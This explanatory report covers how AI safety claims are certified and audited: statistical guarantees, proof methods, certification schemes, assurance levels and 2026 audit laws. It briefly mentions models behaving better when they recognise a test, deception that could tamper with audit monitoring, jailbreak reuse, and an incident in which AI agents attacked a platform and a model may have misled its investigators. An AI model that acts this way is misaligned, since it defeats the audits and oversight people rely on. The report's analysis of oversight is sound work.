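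If the mix of prompts changes, the limit may still hold in a weaker form. Let w be the largest factor by which any prompt becomes more common. The new violation rate is then at most w times the old one:

$$p_{\text{new}}\le w\,p_{\text{old}}$$

If no prompt becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the tested distribution, a guarantee of "below 0.1%" weakens to "below 1%". For a kind of prompt that never appeared in the tested distribution, the ratio w is infinite and the certificate gives no limit.

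Attackers deliberately change the mix of prompts by looking for the few that work and reusing them. If a prompt produces a violation one time in a thousand, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one violation. An evaluator can include known attacks in the distribution, as Lamb and colleagues do with a dataset of jailbreaks. The certificate then covers those attacks in those proportions, but not attacks invented later.

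Finally, the judge has to label the responses correctly. If it misses half of all violations, 300 trials with no flagged violations support only the claim that the violation rate is below 2%. An evaluator who has estimated the judge's error rates can correct for this, but the correction may not hold for a different model or task.

The three events below test each of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Model update | Adversarial user | New use |
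|---|---|---|---|
| Trials are independent random draws | Fails if developers use the old prompts to fix the model and then rerun them | Fails, because attackers build on what worked before | Evaluators need a new random sample |
| The model is the one tested | Fails | Holds, unless the attacker can retrain a downloaded copy | Holds if the checkpoint stays the same |
| The settings are the same | Fails if the new version comes with a new system prompt | Fails if the attacker runs the model privately | Usually fails, because the product has its own instructions and tools |
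| Prompts come from the tested distribution | May hold until users start asking for new things | Fails | Fails |
| The judge is correct | Uncertain, because the new model may phrase violations differently | Uncertain, because the attacker can ask for coded answers | Uncertain, because the old rules may not fit the new task |

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can break the guarantee without any of these events.

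### Guarantees for every small change to an image

Some proofs cover every input in a defined set, including the ones an attacker would choose. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues described for image classifiers in 2019, combines such a proof with sampling. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If at least a share $p_A$ of all noisy copies would get that label, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

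$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, so the share that gets each label cannot change much.

Suppose an evaluator expects the label "cat", and the classifier gives that label to all 1,000 noisy copies of an image. By the Clopper–Pearson method, $p_A$ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, R is about 0.69. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is enough to cover changing every value by just under half a brightness level, out of 255. The guarantee applies to the smoothed procedure, not to the original classifier used on its own.

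Guarding against small changes makes sense for images, since a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat. But an attacker who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues cite later work that certifies language models against changes to a prompt's tokens or their internal representation, but these guarantees cover only prompts close to the original.

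### Compact proofs

The simplest way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input, which is feasible only for tiny tasks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened this kind of proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by using an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different seed, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. This task has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

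The networks gave much more weight to larger numbers and copied whichever number got the most weight. Gross and colleagues used the network's structure to show that if it is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four, so a proof has far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs also relied on the finding that the weight a number gets hardly depends on the last number in the list.

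| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. Neither proof depends on random sampling, so neither has a confidence level. But wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof must assume the worst case. The networks failed on about 0.08% of inputs, while the second proof shows only that they fail on at most 4.7%. That bound is far too loose to show that they meet a safety threshold of 0.1%.

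*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this looseness as useful because it measures the quality of the explanation. A proof based on a more accurate explanation relies less on worst-case assumptions, so it gives a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this among their own proofs.

Worst-case assumptions are also a major obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Suppose 100 unexplained effects can each move an output by one unit up or down. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 10 units, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, the possible errors compounded so much that the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

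### Proofs for larger models in 2026

Research in 2026 extended these methods, but mostly on small models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs, and a related method that finds circuits with provable guarantees, still work only on small models. Part of the difficulty is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and many verification methods replace these products with simpler but looser bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) preserves more of the structure of these products and certifies the attention mechanism itself. It demonstrates this on up to four layers of a synthetic transformer and, in one example, uses the results to remove unneeded parts of a model with 1,218 parameters.

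In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a narrow property at the scale of GPT-2 small: whether the model closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Somani trained a model built from components that are easier to verify, then replaced some of its attention with short programs. The resulting circuit had only three connections. In about 67 seconds, a verifier proved that the circuit chose correctly between single and double marks on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small disturbances to its final internal activity could not change the choice.

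Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its answers, but the proof adds the guarantee about disturbances, which covers infinitely many cases. For the similar task of matching brackets, Somani found no small circuit that was always right, and needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

The quotation proof applies only to the rebuilt model, not the one Somani started with, and only to the fixed set of prompts. Somani reports a counterexample outside that set.

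## Who certifies, and on what evidence

Before relying on a certificate or an audit, a buyer needs to know what the assessor examined. To certify a product, an assessor checks a named system against a requirement, such as that it gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of a defined kind of prompt. Other certificates cover a company's management process, and for these the assessor checks how the company works, for example whether it sets limits before testing and makes someone responsible for acting on the results. A company can therefore meet a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a model that many buyers would consider unsafe.

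In an audit of claims, an outside auditor checks whether a company's statements about its safety work are true. If the company says it tested a model before release and found a violation rate of 0.2%, the auditor might repeat the test and read the release records. The statement can be true even if 0.2% is an unacceptably high rate.

### Two schemes for certifying products

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing audit criteria for machine-learning systems with researchers in Linz since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) calls the core of the approach functional trustworthiness. It requires a precise statistical definition of the situations in which the system will work, minimum performance levels based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples from those situations.

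Suppose a company wants a certificate for software that finds wrist fractures in X-rays. The company would have to specify the patients, hospitals and machines, and how common each is, because the software may do worse on children or on images from older machines. A missed fracture can cause lasting harm, so the certificate might require the software to miss fewer than 2% of them. The assessor would then draw new cases at random from those hospitals. If the software found the fracture in all of 149 independent cases, the assessor could certify the claim with 95% confidence.

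TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have often found poorly defined domains, neglected biases and no controls for changes in the data after release. They have also found data leakage, which would occur here if X-rays of the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data. So the auditors also examine how the developers collected data, built the model and plan to monitor it.

A Swiss scheme covers more topics but leaves more choices to the applicant. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes how Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed it with the certification company CertX. They turned 38 standards, laws and guidance documents into objectives, each with one or more means of compliance, such as procedures, documents or technical tests. The version they describe has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. They also identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as reliability,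 robustness and explainability.

To meet one objective, the applicant chooses suitable metrics for the system's performance, justifies the choice, and states the expected performance on the training, validation and test data. The objective itself sets no minimum score, so two companies could meet it with different thresholds for similar products, unless the certifier rejected one of them. The applicant also makes the first assessment of the system's risk, which the certifier then checks.

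The catalogue of methods is useful because laws and standards rarely specify how to measure robustness. But a method for measuring robustness does not determine how much is enough. Forster and colleagues also caution that developers built many of the software tools with little connection to regulation, so it is not entirely clear whether they are suitable for checking compliance.

### Why general-purpose models do not fit

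Neither scheme could certify a general-purpose model for everything people do with it. TÜV AUSTRIA's approach needs a defined domain, and a chatbot's users can ask about anything. A certifier could define the domain as last month's requests, but a random sample of these would reveal little about rare, dangerous uses. If one request in a million asks for help with a pathogen, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none. The certifier could test such requests separately, but the certificate would cover only those requests.

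A product built on a model is easier to certify than the model itself. If a housing office used a language model to answer tenants' questions about repairs, an assessor could sample real questions, set a limit on wrong answers and test the assistant with its actual instructions and filters. A company that used the same model for medical advice would need a separate certificate.

The Swiss scheme's procedures and documentation requirements could apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, although some of its technical methods suit much simpler systems. For example, the scheme suggests explaining a decision by listing the branches that a decision tree followed or the largest coefficients in a linear regression, but a language model's decisions have no comparably short explanation.

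### The four AI Assurance Levels

Proposals for general-purpose models therefore focus more on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify leading developers' safety and security claims and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The proposal covers the whole company because a test of one product can miss serious risks. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

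Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and differences between documents and practice |
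| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Parts of the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
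| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, plus inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody designing the checks knew about |

Suppose a company says it tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. At AAL-1, auditors would run their own tests but largely trust the company's account of its procedures. At AAL-2, they would reproduce a sample of the internal tests, check the release records and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. At AAL-3, they would follow release decisions as the company made them and search computing records for undisclosed large training runs.

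At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. This level requires several independently chosen audit teams, cryptographic records of how the company trained and used its models, and hardware that can prove what it is running. Auditors would also destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this level may be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

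They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

The levels describe confidence in a conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are poor. They have no error rates. In one of the proposal's examples, an AAL-1 auditor looks for three weeks and finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader learns how long the auditor looked and with what access, but not how likely the audit was to find the ability if it existed. An assurance level can therefore complement a statistical result but not replace it.

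### What current rules require

California's two audit laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors more than models. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges the applicants' expertise and independence. The law sets no safety threshold, does not specify when a changed model needs a new assessment, and does not require developers to hire auditors. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI.

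Under the second law, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that each report must describe the audit's limitations and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. An executive order has since moved the main deadlines in both laws to 2027.

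In November 2026, a state report recommended that California set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). These recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

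From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the safety framework it has written. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides when a modified model needs another review.

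A developer can therefore comply by following a weak framework. Suppose one company's framework allows its safeguards to miss 5% of requests for help with pathogens, and they miss 4%. A second company's framework allows 0.1%, and its safeguards miss 0.2%. Only the first company stays within its limit, although its safeguards miss requests at 20 times the rate of the second's.

Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026. They are due to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern how companies organise their safety work, but they don't limit what a model may do or set a date for retesting a model that has changed.

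The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a measured threshold. Article 9 requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to be tested against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider chooses in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires evaluations with standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, but sets no pass mark. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk based on the amount of computation used to train it, more than 10²⁵ operations, rather than on its behaviour.

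Technical standards are supposed to fill in the Act's details. In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues reported that European standards bodies were still working on them and that there was no detailed scheme for assessing conformity with the Act. An official panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, can issue an alert about a risky general-purpose model. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), such an alert activates the European Commission's investigative powers.

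| Rule | Measure of behaviour | Threshold | Reassessment after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Verification organisations propose their own | None | Not specified |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | Annual audit, and further reviews when the developer's framework calls for them |
| White House Accord deadlines | None | None | None |
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider chooses in advance | The provider chooses in advance | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
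| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Standardised evaluations | No pass mark | No specific trigger in Article 55 |

### When an approval should lapse

A developer that releases a new version every month will release twelve between annual audits, and even identical training can produce models with different weaknesses. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. For high-risk systems in the EU, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A provider might reasonably decide that a small update is not substantial, and only discover through testing that it changed the model's behaviour.

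Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates expire automatically. Each certificate would also state which changes to the model, its safety settings or its deployment require a review. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. They would respond to releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

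According to the proposal, there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require recertification. It makes sense for a certificate for one checkpoint to lapse whenever the weights change, but that rule would be excessive for an audit of a company's security, because a small model update would leave most of that security unaffected.

### Paying the auditor

Developers usually choose and pay their evaluators, who may avoid harsh findings to keep the work. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A METR employee described similar "soft pressure" at a state hearing. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when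 bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

A 2026 investigation shows how dependent an auditor can become on the company it investigates. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR used the credits to run its main tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which read more than 70,000 messages between about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. The free credits do not prove that METR softened its findings.

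SB 813 lets verification organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the results. A developer therefore cannot pay only for a favourable report, but the auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want other payment models and would require them from AAL-3 upwards. Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pool money for evaluations, an idea Anthropic supports. California's expert panel recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

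Assigned auditors would have less reason to please a developer, but they would still need access to its models and records. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. The letter also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports.

### Missing standards and false assurance

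Business groups argue that California has begun regulating auditors too early. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

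Supporters compare AI audits to the financial audits that businesses already depend on. The comparison holds for independence and record-keeping, but financial auditors also have detailed rules for calculating profit, and AI auditors have no equivalent for harmlessness. Removing auditors who hide conflicts of interest from a registry does not settle whether an honest auditor used a good test. SB 813 requires the agency to follow existing standards where practicable, which partly addresses the complaint about fragmentation. Waiting for complete standards would let developers continue to release models with no required outside check.

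A poor audit could be worse than none if it made people trust an unsafe system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. In California, a developer sued over harm can present an audit as relevant evidence, although the audit is not conclusive under SB 813.

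Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test models mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that organisations often do only the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Both could be right, since the law can force a reluctant company to run a test without making it look hard for problems.

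Siegel-Singh proposes that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their work. This will be difficult in Illinois, where developers will publish only redacted summaries of their audits and send the full reports to state officials, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.
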